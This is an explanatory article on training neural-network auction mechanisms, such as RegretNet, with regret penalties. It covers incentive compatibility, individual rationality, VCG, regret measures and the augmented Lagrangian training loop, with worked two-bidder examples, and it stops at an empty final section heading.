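# Training neural-network mechanisms with penalties for gains from misreporting and from refusing to take part

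## Mechanisms, private information and the two incentive conditions

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for reaching a joint decision among people who each have private information about themselves. In an auction, for example, the seller would like to know what each bidder would pay, but bidders have a reason not to reveal it. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, known beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Economists have mostly derived such rules by hand. Since about 2017, computer scientists have also written the rule as a neural network and trained it on simulated participants. Training optimises a goal such as social welfare or revenue, and extra terms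 in the loss penalise any gain a participant could make by lying or by staying away.

### One item, two bidders

Ana and Ben want the same painting. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, and each knows only their own value, which is called their type. In a direct mechanism, every agent (here, Ana and Ben) reports a type, and the reports determine the allocation (who gets the item, or with what probability) and each agent's payment. An agent's utility is the value of what it receives minus what it pays. A misreport is a report that differs from the agent's true type.

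It would be easy to give the painting to the person who values it most if both bidders told the truth. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes two obvious payment rules that give them a reason to lie. If the winner pays nothing, both bidders gain by reporting enormous values. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest winner gets zero utility, so Ana does better to report slightly more than she expects Ben to report. If she guesses too low, Ben gets the painting even if she values it more.

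William Vickrey's 1961 answer was to let the highest bidder win and pay the second-highest bid. With honest reports, Ana wins, pays 0.5 and has a utility of 0.3, while Ben has 0. Ana cannot do better by misreporting, because any report above 0.5 still wins at the price set by Ben's report, and any report below 0.5 loses her the painting. Ben could win by reporting 0.9, but he would then pay 0.8 for a painting worth 0.5 to him, giving him a utility of −0.3. If he reports anything under 0.8, he still loses and his utility stays at 0. Staying out gives either of them 0, which is 0.3 worse for Ana and no better for Ben.

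The same argument works for any values. A bidder's report determines only whether they buy at a price set by someone else's report, and an honest bidder buys exactly when their value exceeds that price. However, the argument covers only one bidder lying at a time. Ana could gain by bribing Ben to report 0, and the second-price rule doesn't prevent this.

### Incentive compatibility and individual rationality

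The two conditions just checked for Ana and Ben are called incentive compatibility (IC) and individual rationality (IR). IC means that no agent gains by misreporting, and IR means that no truthful agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. Each has stronger and weaker forms. Below, vᵢ is agent i's true type, vᵢ′ is a misreport, r₋ᵢ is any list of reports by the other agents, and v₋ᵢ is the list of their true types. uᵢ(vᵢ; r) is the utility of an agent with true type vᵢ when the full list of reports is r. For a single item, this is vᵢ × aᵢ(r) − pᵢ(r), where aᵢ is the probability that agent i gets the item and pᵢ is agent i's payment. E is an average over the distribution of types.

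| Condition | Inequality | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy IC | uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ′, r₋ᵢ), for all i, vᵢ, vᵢ′, r₋ᵢ | Truth is a best report whatever the others report |
| Bayesian IC | E[uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ)], averaging over v₋ᵢ, for all i, vᵢ, vᵢ′ | Truth is a best report on average, when the others are truthful |
| Ex post IR | uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ 0, for all i, vᵢ, r₋ᵢ | A truthful agent never regrets having taken part |
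| Interim IR | E[uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, averaging over v₋ᵢ, for all i, vᵢ | An agent that knows only its own type expects no loss |
| Ex ante IR | E[uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0, averaging over all types, for all i | An agent that does not yet know its own type expects no loss |

The zero in the IR rows is the utility of staying out. If staying out is worth something else, that figure takes its place.

The second-price auction satisfies every row, but a small change can make it satisfy some rows and fail others. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. The seller gives the painting to the higher bidder but charges each bidder half the square of its report, win or lose. If the other bidder is truthful, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r and has an expected gain of v × r − r²/2. This is largest at r = v, so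 Bayesian IC holds. The truthful bidder's expected gain is v²/2, which is never negative, so interim IR holds. But when Ben, whose value is 0.5, loses to Ana, who reports 0.8, he still pays 0.125, so ex post IR fails. Had he known Ana's report, he would have reported slightly more than 0.8 and paid about 0.32 for a painting worth 0.5 to him, so dominant-strategy IC fails too.

Adding a compulsory fee of 0.1 per bidder to the ordinary second-price auction keeps it truthful, because the fee does not depend on anyone's report. Ex ante IR holds because, before learning their values, the bidders each expect to gain 1/6 from the auction, which is more than the fee. Interim IR fails because a bidder who learns that the painting is worth less than about 0.45 to them expects to lose by taking part.

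Conitzer's dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* notes that the interim guarantee also assumes that an agent's beliefs about the others match the true distribution. The dominant-strategy and ex post forms don't need this assumption, which is a large part of their appeal. The literature does not always use these labels consistently. The Academy's longer background paper, *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), at one point uses "ex ante" for a participation constraint that each trader evaluates when it already knows its own type, which is the interim condition.

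### Why it is enough to search among truthful mechanisms

A designer loses no achievable outcomes by requiring honesty, because a truthful direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism, including one with several rounds of bidding and some predictable lying. Allan Gibbard first formulated this result, known as the revelation principle, in 1973, and Myerson and others extended it.

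The proof starts with any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t). A new mechanism asks each agent for a type and then sends the matching message on the agent's behalf. Conitzer describes this as an interface layer that plays the old game for the agent. If an agent of type t could gain by reporting t′ to this layer, it could also have gained in the old game by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

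In a pay-your-bid auction with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bidder bids half their value in equilibrium. In the equivalent direct mechanism, bidders report their values, the higher report wins the painting, and the winner pays half of what they reported. If Ana values the painting at 0.8 and wins, she pays 0.4, the same as in the auction, and she can't gain on average by misreporting.

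The revelation principle preserves one chosen equilibrium, but the new mechanism may have other, worse ones. It also assumes that agents work out their best strategies without error, which Conitzer goes on to question. Indirect mechanisms remain useful, since, as Nisan notes, a mechanism with several rounds can greatly reduce how much the participants have to communicate. However, the principle greatly simplifies the design problem. Instead of searching through all conceivable games, the designer only has to search through functions that map reported types to allocations and payments and satisfy the IC inequalities, and a neural network can represent such a function.

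### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

For one goal, social welfare, the best such function has been known since the early 1970s. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalised Vickrey's auction to arbitrary joint decisions, and the result carries all three names, usually shortened to VCG. Each agent reports a value for every possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome x* with the highest total reported value, and agent i pays

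pᵢ = (the highest total value the others could reach without i) − (the total value the others get from x*).

Each agent pays for the harm their presence does to the others. With one painting, this is Vickrey's rule again. Without Ana, Ben would get the painting, which he values at 0.5. With her he gets nothing, so she pays 0.5. Ana gets the painting whether or not Ben takes part, so he pays nothing.

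Agent i's utility is its own value for x*, plus the others' reported value for x*, minus a term that i's report does not affect. The mechanism chooses x* to maximise total reported value, so if agent i reports its values truthfully, the mechanism maximises agent i's utility and no other report can do better. Conversely, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont later proved that if agents may have any values at all, every mechanism that is efficient and truthful in dominant strategies must use payments of this form, which can differ only in the term that agent i's report does not affect.

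VCG can leave an agent worse off for taking part, and it can run a deficit. Kevin Leyton-Brown's lecture slides, *The VCG Mechanism*, give conditions that rule out each problem. VCG satisfies ex post IR if removing an agent never makes new outcomes possible and no agent has a negative value for an outcome that the others could choose without it. It never runs a deficit if, whenever one agent leaves, the others can do at least as well as before. Ordinary auctions meet all three conditions, the last because removing a bidder only reduces competition.

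Trade fails that last test. Suppose Ben already owns the painting and Ana wants to buy it. Under VCG, Ana gets the painting and pays Ben's value of 0.5, while Ben receives Ana's value of 0.8, so an outsider must supply the other 0.3. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no truthful and voluntary rule for fully efficient trade can avoid such a subsidy. A shared project fails as well. If a footbridge costs 1 and is worth 0.8 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, building it is efficient. Each pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, which is 0.5 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben, so together they cover only 0.7 of the cost.

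*Deep Learning Meets Mechanism Design* (Sankar, Rao and colleagues, 2024) lists individual rationality and weak budget balance (payments in at least cover payments out) as properties of VCG without stating any conditions. This is correct for selling auctions, the paper's main subject, but too strong for mechanisms in general.

A surplus can also be a problem. Ana's 0.5 is the price when a seller runs the auction, but when friends are deciding who gets a shared object, the money has to leave the group. Returning it in a way that depends on their own reports would give them a reason to lie.

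### Welfare and revenue

Social welfare is the sum of the agents' utilities. If the seller is included, payments cancel out. In the second-price auction, Ana gets 0.3, Ben gets 0 and the seller gets 0.5, for a total of 0.8, which is Ana's value for the painting. Revenue is the seller's part alone, and a different rule maximises it.

In 1981, Myerson worked out which auction of a single item earns the seller the most on average. If the bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5, however many bidders there are. When Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.3, the minimum price makes Ana pay 0.5 instead of 0.3. When their values are 0.4 and 0.3, the seller keeps the painting despite having no use for it. Averaged over all possible pairs of values, the minimum price raises revenue from 0.33 to 0.42 and lowers welfare from 0.67 to 0.58.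 The auction is truthful and voluntary with or without the minimum price, so a designer cannot choose between the two versions using the IC and IR conditions alone.

### Several items, and the turn to computation

Myerson's solution depends on the type being a single number. With several items, a type is a list of numbers, and an agent can overstate one while understating another, so there are many more lies to guard against and no simple order in which to check them. Even with one buyer and two items, selling the items separately can be suboptimal. If each item's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, selling the two separately at the best price, 0.5 each, earns 0.5 on average. The optimal rule offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86, and earns roughly 0.55. For several bidders, *Automated Mechanism Design*, a March 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues,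 reports that almost nothing analytical is known about revenue-maximising dominant-strategy auctions beyond Myerson's single item and one case in which each value can take only two levels.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed in 2002 to let a computer find the rule. If each type comes from a finite list, the unknowns are the allocation probabilities and payments for every combination of types. The goal is a linear function of these unknowns, and every IC and IR condition is a linear inequality. The result is a linear program, which is routine to solve but quickly becomes very large. Suppose there are two bidders and three items, and each value is rounded to one of five levels. Each bidder then has 5³ = 125 possible types, so there are 15,625 combinations. Each combination needs six allocation probabilities and two payments, or about 10⁵ unknowns in total. Each bidder also has 124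 possible misreports per combination, and ruling them all out takes nearly four million constraints. With ten levels per value, this number would rise to about two billion.

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) ran the five-level version with a commercial solver in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, which introduced the auction network RegretNet. The solver took 69 hours, while training RegretNet on the same setting took about nine, and finer grids did not finish within a week. Rounding real values to the five levels also let bidders gain 0.019 on average by lying and made some of them pay more than their items were worth. In 2025, Curry and colleagues still described accurate grids as very hard to handle in practice, even for a few items.

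A neural network avoids the grid. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes the reported values as input and outputs allocation probabilities and payments. Each training step draws a random batch of type combinations from the assumed distribution, runs the network on them, and scores the result with a single number, the loss, which could be, for instance, the negative of average revenue. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and moves every parameter a little that way. Repeating this with new batches is called gradient descent. Dütting and colleagues used 640,000 sampled combinations in batches of 128. Training requires a way to score the network's output, but no correct answers for it to copy. It also requires samples, and Curry and colleagues caution that most work in the area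 assumes hundreds of thousands of them, which real bidding records may not provide.

Training uses bidders' true types, so every simulated bidder reports truthfully. If the loss rewards only revenue, the best mechanism that never charges bidders more than an item is worth to them gives the painting to the highest bidder and charges the full report, which is 0.8 for Ana. This is the pay-your-bid auction, but a real Ana would not report 0.8 in it.

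## Regret: measuring the gain from misreporting

If Ana reports her true value of 0.8 in the pay-your-bid auction, she wins but only breaks even. If she reports slightly more than 0.5, she still beats Ben and gains about 0.3. Her regret is the most she could gain by misreporting, which here is 0.3. Training can reduce regret step by step because it is an amount, whereas incentive compatibility is a yes-or-no property that gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

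### Where the maximum and the average sit

Let gᵢ(v, vᵢ′) be what agent i gains by reporting vᵢ′ instead of its true type vᵢ, when v is the list of everyone's true types and the others are truthful:

gᵢ(v, vᵢ′) = uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

Each measure of regret takes a maximum of this gain over misreports. They differ in whether, and at what point, they average over types.

| Measure | Formula | What the agent knows when it picks its lie |
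|---|---|---|
| Ex post regret at profile v | max over vᵢ′ of gᵢ(v, vᵢ′) | Everyone's type |
| Expected ex post regret | E over v of [max over vᵢ′ of gᵢ(v, vᵢ′)] | Everyone's type, in each profile |
| Interim regret at type vᵢ | max over vᵢ′ of [E over v₋ᵢ of gᵢ(v, vᵢ′)] | Its own type |
| Mean interim regret | E over vᵢ of [interim regret at vᵢ] | Its own type |
| Worst-case ex post regret | max over v of [ex post regret at v] | Everyone's type |
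| Worst-case interim regret | max over vᵢ of [interim regret at vᵢ] | Its own type |

In expected ex post regret, the maximum is inside the average over rivals' reports, so the agent can choose a different lie for each list of reports. In interim regret, the maximum is outside that average, so the agent must choose one lie for all the lists. Choosing case by case can't do worse than choosing once, so expected ex post regret is never smaller than mean interim regret. Dütting, Fischer and colleagues (2012) point this out in a footnote to *Payment Rules through Discriminant-Based Classifiers*.

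Interim regret is closer to what a real bidder could expect to gain, since bidders rarely see each other's sealed reports. But like Bayesian IC and interim IR, it relies on correct beliefs about rivals, and it doesn't cover a bidder who learns the other reports through a leak.

### The first-price auction, step by step

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Suppose two truthful bidders have independent values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A truthful bidder always gets a utility of 0, so its regret is the highest utility it could get by misreporting.

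For the ex post version, take a bidder with value v whose rival reports t. If t is below v, the best lie is a report just above t, which still wins, at a price of about t. The regret is v − t, the winning margin. If t is above v, winning would cost more than v, so the regret is 0. With v fixed, averaging over the rival's report gives

∫₀ᵛ (v − t) dt = v²/2,

and averaging this over the bidder's own value gives

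∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6.

The winning margin itself averages 1/3, but each bidder wins only half the time.

For the interim version, the bidder knows v but not t. A report of b wins with probability b and leaves a profit of v − b, so the expected gain is b(v − b). Its slope, v − 2b, is zero at b = v/2. The interim regret is therefore v/2 × v/2 = v²/4, and its average is

∫₀¹ v²/4 dv = 1/12.

If Ana values the painting at 0.8 and doesn't know Ben's report, her best report is 0.4, which gains her 0.16 on average. If she could see his report before choosing her own, she would gain 0.32 on average.

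Both calculations assume that the rival is honest. If Ben bids half his value, as he would in equilibrium, Ana's report of 0.4 wins whenever his value is below 0.8, so she expects to gain 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, twice her interim regret. A positive regret therefore doesn't predict how people will play. In 2012, Dütting and colleagues wrote that they knew of nothing that low regret directly implies about equilibrium, except that if regret is zero on all inputs, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

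### What zero regret implies

Regret can't be negative, because the truthful report is one of the options in the maximum and gains 0. So if expected ex post regret is zero, regret is zero and the truthful report is a best report at every profile, except perhaps on a set of profiles with probability zero.

Dominant-strategy IC appears to require more than zero average regret when the other agents are honest, because it also covers cases in which they lie. This difference disappears if the distribution has full support, meaning every region of the type space has some probability. Any false report by Ben is then also a value he might really have had, so the average already includes it. If the training samples contained only cases in which Ben's value was within 0.1 of Ana's, zero regret would not show whether Ana should be honest when she values the painting at 0.8 and Ben reports 0.1.

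Dütting and colleagues stated the equivalence in the 2019 RegretNet paper and added the exception for events of probability zero in their 2021 version. Suppose the seller in a second-price auction fines anyone who reports exactly 0.5. A bidder whose value is exactly 0.5 would lie, but such a bidder has probability zero, so expected regret stays at zero. A large bonus for reporting exactly 0.5 would make expected regret positive, because bidders with any other value would lie to collect it. The exception hardly matters for networks whose outputs change continuously with the reports, because regret then changes continuously too and can't be positive at one profile and zero all around it.

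Zero interim regret at every type gives only Bayesian IC. The auction from the previous section in which both bidders pay half the square of their reports, win or lose, has zero interim regret. But if Ana's value is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.5, Ana could gain 0.195 ex post by reporting just over 0.5, and Ben could gain 0.305 by reporting just over 0.8. Expected ex post regret is 23/120 per bidder, or about 0.19, compared with 1/6 in the first-price auction, which is not Bayesian IC. A designer who minimised expected ex post regret would therefore prefer the first-price auction, even though the other has zero interim regret.

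### A small average with a large worst case

Training usually leaves some regret. *Differentiable Economics*, a review article on machine learning in economic design, describes RegretNet as not exactly strategy-proof (another name for dominant-strategy IC). The meaning of a small positive average regret depends on how the gains from misreporting are spread over types.

Suppose the second-price auction is changed so that a winner who reported more than 0.999 pays its own report. Bidders with values up to 0.999, who make up 99.9% of types, still have no reason to lie, because reporting above 0.999 could only make them pay more than the painting is worth to them. A bidder with a higher value gets 0 by being honest. By reporting 0.998, the same bidder would almost always win and pay the rival's report, for an average gain of about 0.5. Expected ex post regret is therefore about 0.001 × 0.5 =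 0.0005, roughly one three-hundredth of the first-price auction's. The worst-case ex post regret is close to 1, as in the first-price auction, and occurs when a bidder with a value near 1 meets a rival with a value near 0.

An auction in which every bidder could gain exactly 0.0005 by lying would have the same average. Dütting and colleagues argued in 2012 that some regret is acceptable because strategic behaviour has a cost, such as the effort of working out a good lie, and agents will be truthful if this cost is higher than the gain they expect. Suppose the cost is 0.01. If everyone can gain 0.0005, nobody lies, but in the altered second-price auction nearly everyone with a value above 0.999 lies, and these bidders win almost every auction they enter.

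Average regret limits how common large gains can be. If expected ex post regret is ε, at most a share ε/c of profiles can have regret of c or more. With an average of 0.0005, gains of 0.01 or more can occur in at most 5% of profiles, and gains of 0.5 or more in at most 0.1%.

*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) uses the worst-case interim measure instead. It calls a mechanism γ-incentive compatible if no agent of any type can gain more than γ in expected utility by misreporting while the others are truthful. By this standard, the altered second-price auction, with a γ of about 0.5, is worse than the first-price auction, where interim regret is largest at v = 1 and equals 1/4. The paper leaves out worst-case ex post regret because it does not depend on the distribution of types, so samples from that distribution can't measure it. Dütting and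 colleagues, for example, tested RegretNet on 10,000 sampled profiles. In a sample of that size, a given bidder's value would exceed 0.999 about ten times, but a flaw affecting one type in ten million would almost certainly not appear.

The choice also depends on who is measuring regret. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* distinguishes an advertiser, who wants the regret at its own known valuation, from a demand-side platform, which bids for many advertisers and needs the worst-case regret over all valuations.

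### Regret relative to the stakes

Regret is in the same units as the agents' values. If the painting is worth up to $1 million instead of up to 1, the first-price auction's expected ex post regret becomes about $167,000 per bidder, although the incentives are unchanged. For the same reason, a regret of 0.001 matters less in an auction of ten items than in an auction of one. Dividing regret by welfare corrects for scale. In the first-price auction with truthful bidders, the winner's value averages 2/3 and the two bidders' regrets add up to 1/3, so total regret is half of welfare. Dividing by the bidders' utility would not work here, because truthful bidders' utility is zero.

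Another kind of relative measure avoids the search for the best lie. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposed an index for online advertising auctions that an analyst can compute by scaling bids slightly up and down and recording what happens. Let x(b) be the probability that a bidder who reports b wins, p(b) its expected payment, and û(b) = b × x(b) − p(b) the utility of a bidder whose value really is b. The index is

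lim α→0 of (E[û((1+α)v)] − E[û((1−α)v)]) / (2α × E[v × x(v)]).

In a truthful auction, Myerson's work implies that a bidder's utility rises with its value at a rate equal to its probability of winning, x(v). Raising the value by 2αv, from (1−α)v to (1+α)v, therefore raises the utility by about 2αv × x(v), and the index is 1. In a first-price auction, û is always 0, so the index is 0. If the winner pays κ times its own bid plus 1 − κ times the second-highest bid, the index is 1 − κ.

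In *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021) explain that a bidder can gain by shading its bids (scaling them all down slightly) when the index is below 1, and by raising them when it is above 1. They chose the index partly because it extends to repeated auctions, where they found it unclear how to define regret. Each round of a second-price auction is truthful on its own, but bidders have a reason to shade if the seller uses today's bids to set tomorrow's minimum price. For example, a single buyer whose value is uniform between 0 and 1 has an average value of 0.5, and the revenue-maximizing minimum price, 0.5, earns the seller 0.25 on average in the next round. Their formula gives an index of 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

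The index covers only small changes in bids, so it doesn't show how much a bidder should shade its bids or how much it would gain by doing so. The index is also an average, so one type's gain from shading can cancel another's gain from raising its bids, and the index can be 1 in an auction that isn't truthful. The table compares the index with the regret measures for two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

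| Auction | Expected ex post regret | Mean interim regret | Worst-case interim regret | Worst-case ex post regret | Bid-scaling index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First-price | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Both pay half the square of their report | 0.192 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second-price, but winners reporting over 0.999 pay their report | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

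The index of −0.5 in the last row comes from bidders just above the boundary. Scaling all bids down by a tiny fraction α moves a share of about α of the types below 0.999, and each of them gains about 0.5, which is large for such a small change in bids. Deng and colleagues note that the index can't be negative if a truthful bidder's utility never falls as its value rises, but in this auction that utility drops from about 0.5 to 0 at the boundary.

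### The measure's origin in classification

Economists and computer scientists judged mechanisms by regret before anyone trained a network on it, and Deng and colleagues cite a 2001 example by David Parkes and co-authors. Parkes also co-wrote the 2012 paper that turned expected ex post regret into a training target. Their method keeps the rule for who gets what fixed and learns only the payments, using a support vector machine, an older classification method that scores every possible label and picks the highest-scoring one.

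The link between payments and classification is that, in a strategy-proof mechanism, each agent effectively faces a price list. The price of each outcome depends only on the others' reports, and the agent receives the outcome with the highest value minus price. Dütting and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict an agent's outcome from everyone's types, and required the score of each outcome to have the form

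w × (the agent's value for the outcome) + (a term that depends only on the outcome and the others' reports).

Dividing the second term by −w gives the price. For a single item that goes to the highest bidder, a perfect classifier can use w = 1 and a second term equal to minus the highest rival report if the bidder wins and 0 if the bidder loses, which gives Vickrey's second-price rule.

If the classifier predicts correctly, the agent receives its favourite outcome at the listed prices and has no regret. If not, its regret is at most the gap between the highest score and the score of the outcome it received, divided by w. Suppose the price for winning is 0.6 and the fixed rule gives the painting to someone who values it at 0.5. That agent loses 0.1 but could have reported a low value and paid nothing, so its regret is 0.1. The bound is exact if each agent can obtain every outcome through some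 report. In that case, among the payment rules the classifier can represent, the one with the lowest average score gap also has the lowest expected ex post regret. The average is taken after finding the best misreport for each profile of types, because a classifier's error is an average over examples and each example is one profile. The authors also found interim regret appealing, but it didn't seem to fit this framework.

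They tested the method on two problems for which no payments can make honesty a dominant strategy. One uses a fast greedy procedure to allocate bundles of items, and the other assigns items to make the least satisfied agent as well off as possible. Expected regret was low even when the classifier was only moderately accurate, and lower than with simple payments based on VCG.

RegretNet kept the measure but not the fixed outcome rule. Its network learns allocations and payments together, and Dütting and colleagues estimate each bidder's regret from L sampled profiles v⁽¹⁾, …, v⁽ᴸ⁾ as

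(1/L) × Σ over ℓ of [max over vᵢ′ of gᵢ(v⁽ˡ⁾, vᵢ′)].

The classifier could find the maximum by comparing the scores of finitely many outcomes. RegretNet has no such finite list, so training has to search for the most profitable misreport in every sampled profile.

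## Training with a regret penalty

RegretNet consists of two neural networks that both take the bidders' reports as input. The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets each item, and the payment network outputs what each bidder pays. Dütting and colleagues trained the networks with two nested searches. The inner search changes simulated bidders' reports to find profitable lies. The outer search changes the networks' parameters to raise revenue and reduce the gains from those lies.

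### The allocation and payment networks

Both networks consist of layers of nodes, usually 100 per layer. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The weights are the parameters that training adjusts. The input is the full list of reports, with one number for each bidder and item.

For each item, the last layer of the allocation network produces one score per bidder, plus a score for a dummy bidder that stands for leaving the item unsold. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose Ana reports 0.8 for the painting and Ben reports 0.5, and the network gives Ana a score of 2, Ben 1 and the dummy 0. The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Ana wins with probability 0.67, Ben wins with probability 0.24, and the seller keeps the painting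 with probability 0.09.

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are, so the network can't allocate the same item twice. They also change smoothly with the reports, which both searches need. If the painting went to the highest bidder, a small change in a losing report wouldn't affect the loser's utility, so the slope of that utility would be zero.

The payment network outputs one number per bidder, which a sigmoid function converts to a fraction between 0 and 1. The bidder pays that fraction of its expected value, calculated from its reported values. If Ana's fraction is 0.6, she pays 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.32, and her utility is about 0.21. A truthful bidder never pays more than its expected value, so RegretNet is individually rational.

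Bidders may also value a pair of items at more or less than the sum of their separate values. The allocation network then needs a probability for every bundle. It computes one set of scores for each bidder and another for each item, applies softmax to each set, and takes the smallest of the relevant results, so the probabilities for any bidder or item add up to at most 1. The probabilities may still not match any lottery over real allocations. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, each of two bidders gets both items with probability 1/4, and the first bidder also gets each item alone with probability 3/8. One bidder or the other gets both items half the time, so the first bidder can get a single item at most half the time, but its probabilities for single items add up to 3/4. An extra softmax rules out such cases for two items, and Dütting and colleagues left larger numbers of items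 to future work.

### Searching for the most profitable lie

For every bidder in every sampled profile, the training program keeps a current misreport. It holds the other reports fixed, computes the slope of the bidder's utility with respect to the misreport, and moves the misreport a small step in the direction that increases utility. The networks take the misreport as input, but the program values what the bidder receives at its true type. Suppose a report of 0.6 gives Ana a winning probability of 0.60 and a payment fraction of 0.55. She pays 0.55 × 0.60 × 0.6, or about 0.20, for a chance at the painting that is worth 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 to her. Her utility is about 0.28, which is 0.07 more than she gets by reporting truthfully.

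Dütting and colleagues took 25 such steps for each update of the networks. They stored the misreports and resumed from them when the same profiles came up in the next pass through the data.

The program then treats the misreport vᵢ′ as a constant and computes how the gain from it changes with the network parameters w:

gᵢ = gradient with respect to w of [uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)]

A change in w also shifts the best misreport slightly, but the program can ignore this because the slope of the utility is zero at its maximum, so a small shift in the misreport has almost no effect on the utility. Moving the parameters against gᵢ lowers the utility of the misreport relative to that of the truthful report.

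All of this depends on the search finding a lie close to the best one. Suppose a seller always sells to one buyer, whose value v is uniform between 0 and 1, and charges a fraction a of the report. The buyer's best lie is to report 0, which saves a × v. If a = 0.02 and v = 0.8, the true regret is 0.016. The slope of the buyer's utility with respect to the report is −0.02, so plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 lowers the report by only 0.002 per step. After 25 steps from the truth, the report is 0.75 and the gain is 0.001. The gradient gᵢ is also 16 times too small, because it is proportional to the distance between the truth and the lie.

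Dütting and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent slopes. In this example Adam would move the report by about 0.1 per step and reach 0 in eight steps. Adam does not help in the same way when the utility has several peaks and the search climbs a low one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) reports that badly configured searches systematically understate regret, and that a converged estimate can take hundreds of hours, far longer than training the mechanism.

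### Weighing regret against revenue

The same seller shows why the form of the penalty matters. Average revenue and average regret both equal x = a/2, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

With a linear penalty of weight λ, the loss is −x + λx = (λ − 1)x. If λ is below 1, the best choice is a = 1, the pay-your-bid rule. If λ is above 1, the best choice is a = 0, and the seller gives the item away. No fixed weight makes a small, nonzero regret the single best choice, and a small error in a weight near 1 can switch the result from one extreme to the other.

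A squared penalty gives a loss of −x + (ρ/2)x², whose minimum is at x = 1/ρ if ρ is at least 2. Regret falls from 0.25 at ρ = 4 to 0.01 at ρ = 100, but it never reaches zero. Large values of ρ also make the loss steeply curved, and gradient descent with a learning rate above 2/ρ overshoots the minimum by more at every step.

The augmented Lagrangian method uses both terms and adjusts the linear one during training. With L sampled profiles and rgtᵢ for the estimated regret of bidder i, RegretNet minimises

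C(w; λ) = −(1/L) × Σ over ℓ and i of pᵢ(v⁽ˡ⁾) + Σ over i of λᵢ × rgtᵢ + (ρ/2) × Σ over i of rgtᵢ²

and from time to time updates each multiplier by the rule

λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρ × rgtᵢ.

If training for the toy seller starts with λ = 0 and ρ = 4, the first solution is x = 0.25, and the multiplier rises to 0 + 4 × 0.25 = 1. The linear penalty then cancels the revenue exactly, leaving a loss of 2x², so the next solution is x = 0. Regret is now zero, so the multiplier stays at 1. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the seller charges the full report for two rounds while λ rises to 0.5 and then 1, and charges nothing in the third. In both cases the method finds the critical weight with a moderate ρ, and the designer doesn't need to know that weight in advance.

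An earlier version of the RegretNet paper squares the sum of the bidders' regrets, but its gradient formula is for the sum of the squared regrets.

### The training loop

In practice, training takes small steps on both the network's parameters and the multipliers, rather than solving for the best parameters between multiplier updates. Algorithm 1 in the paper, with Dütting and colleagues' settings, runs as follows.

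1. Take the next batch of 128 value profiles, together with the misreports stored for them, or random misreports on the first pass.
2. For each bidder in each profile, move the misreport uphill 25 times with a learning rate of 0.1.
3. At the misreports found, compute each bidder's regret and the gradient gᵢ, averaged over the batch.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is minus the gradient of average revenue plus Σ over i of (λᵢ + ρ × rgtᵢ) × gᵢ, and move w a small step against it, with a learning rate of 0.001.
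5. After every 100th batch, add ρ × rgtᵢ to each λᵢ.

The bracket in step 4 is the effective weight on bidder i's regret. Its first part builds up from past regret, and its second responds to current regret. Dütting and colleagues also raised ρ every two passes through the data, starting from 1. Their training plots show that, with this schedule, revenue dominates the early passes and the later passes push regret down.

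One pass through 640,000 profiles takes 5,000 batches, and the full run of up to 80 passes updates the networks 400,000 times. Step 2 takes most of the computation because each bidder's misreport needs its own run of the networks. An auction with five bidders requires 125 runs per profile for the search and one for revenue. Training took about 11 hours even for one bidder and two items. The trained networks compute allocations and payments in a few milliseconds.

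### What RegretNet achieved

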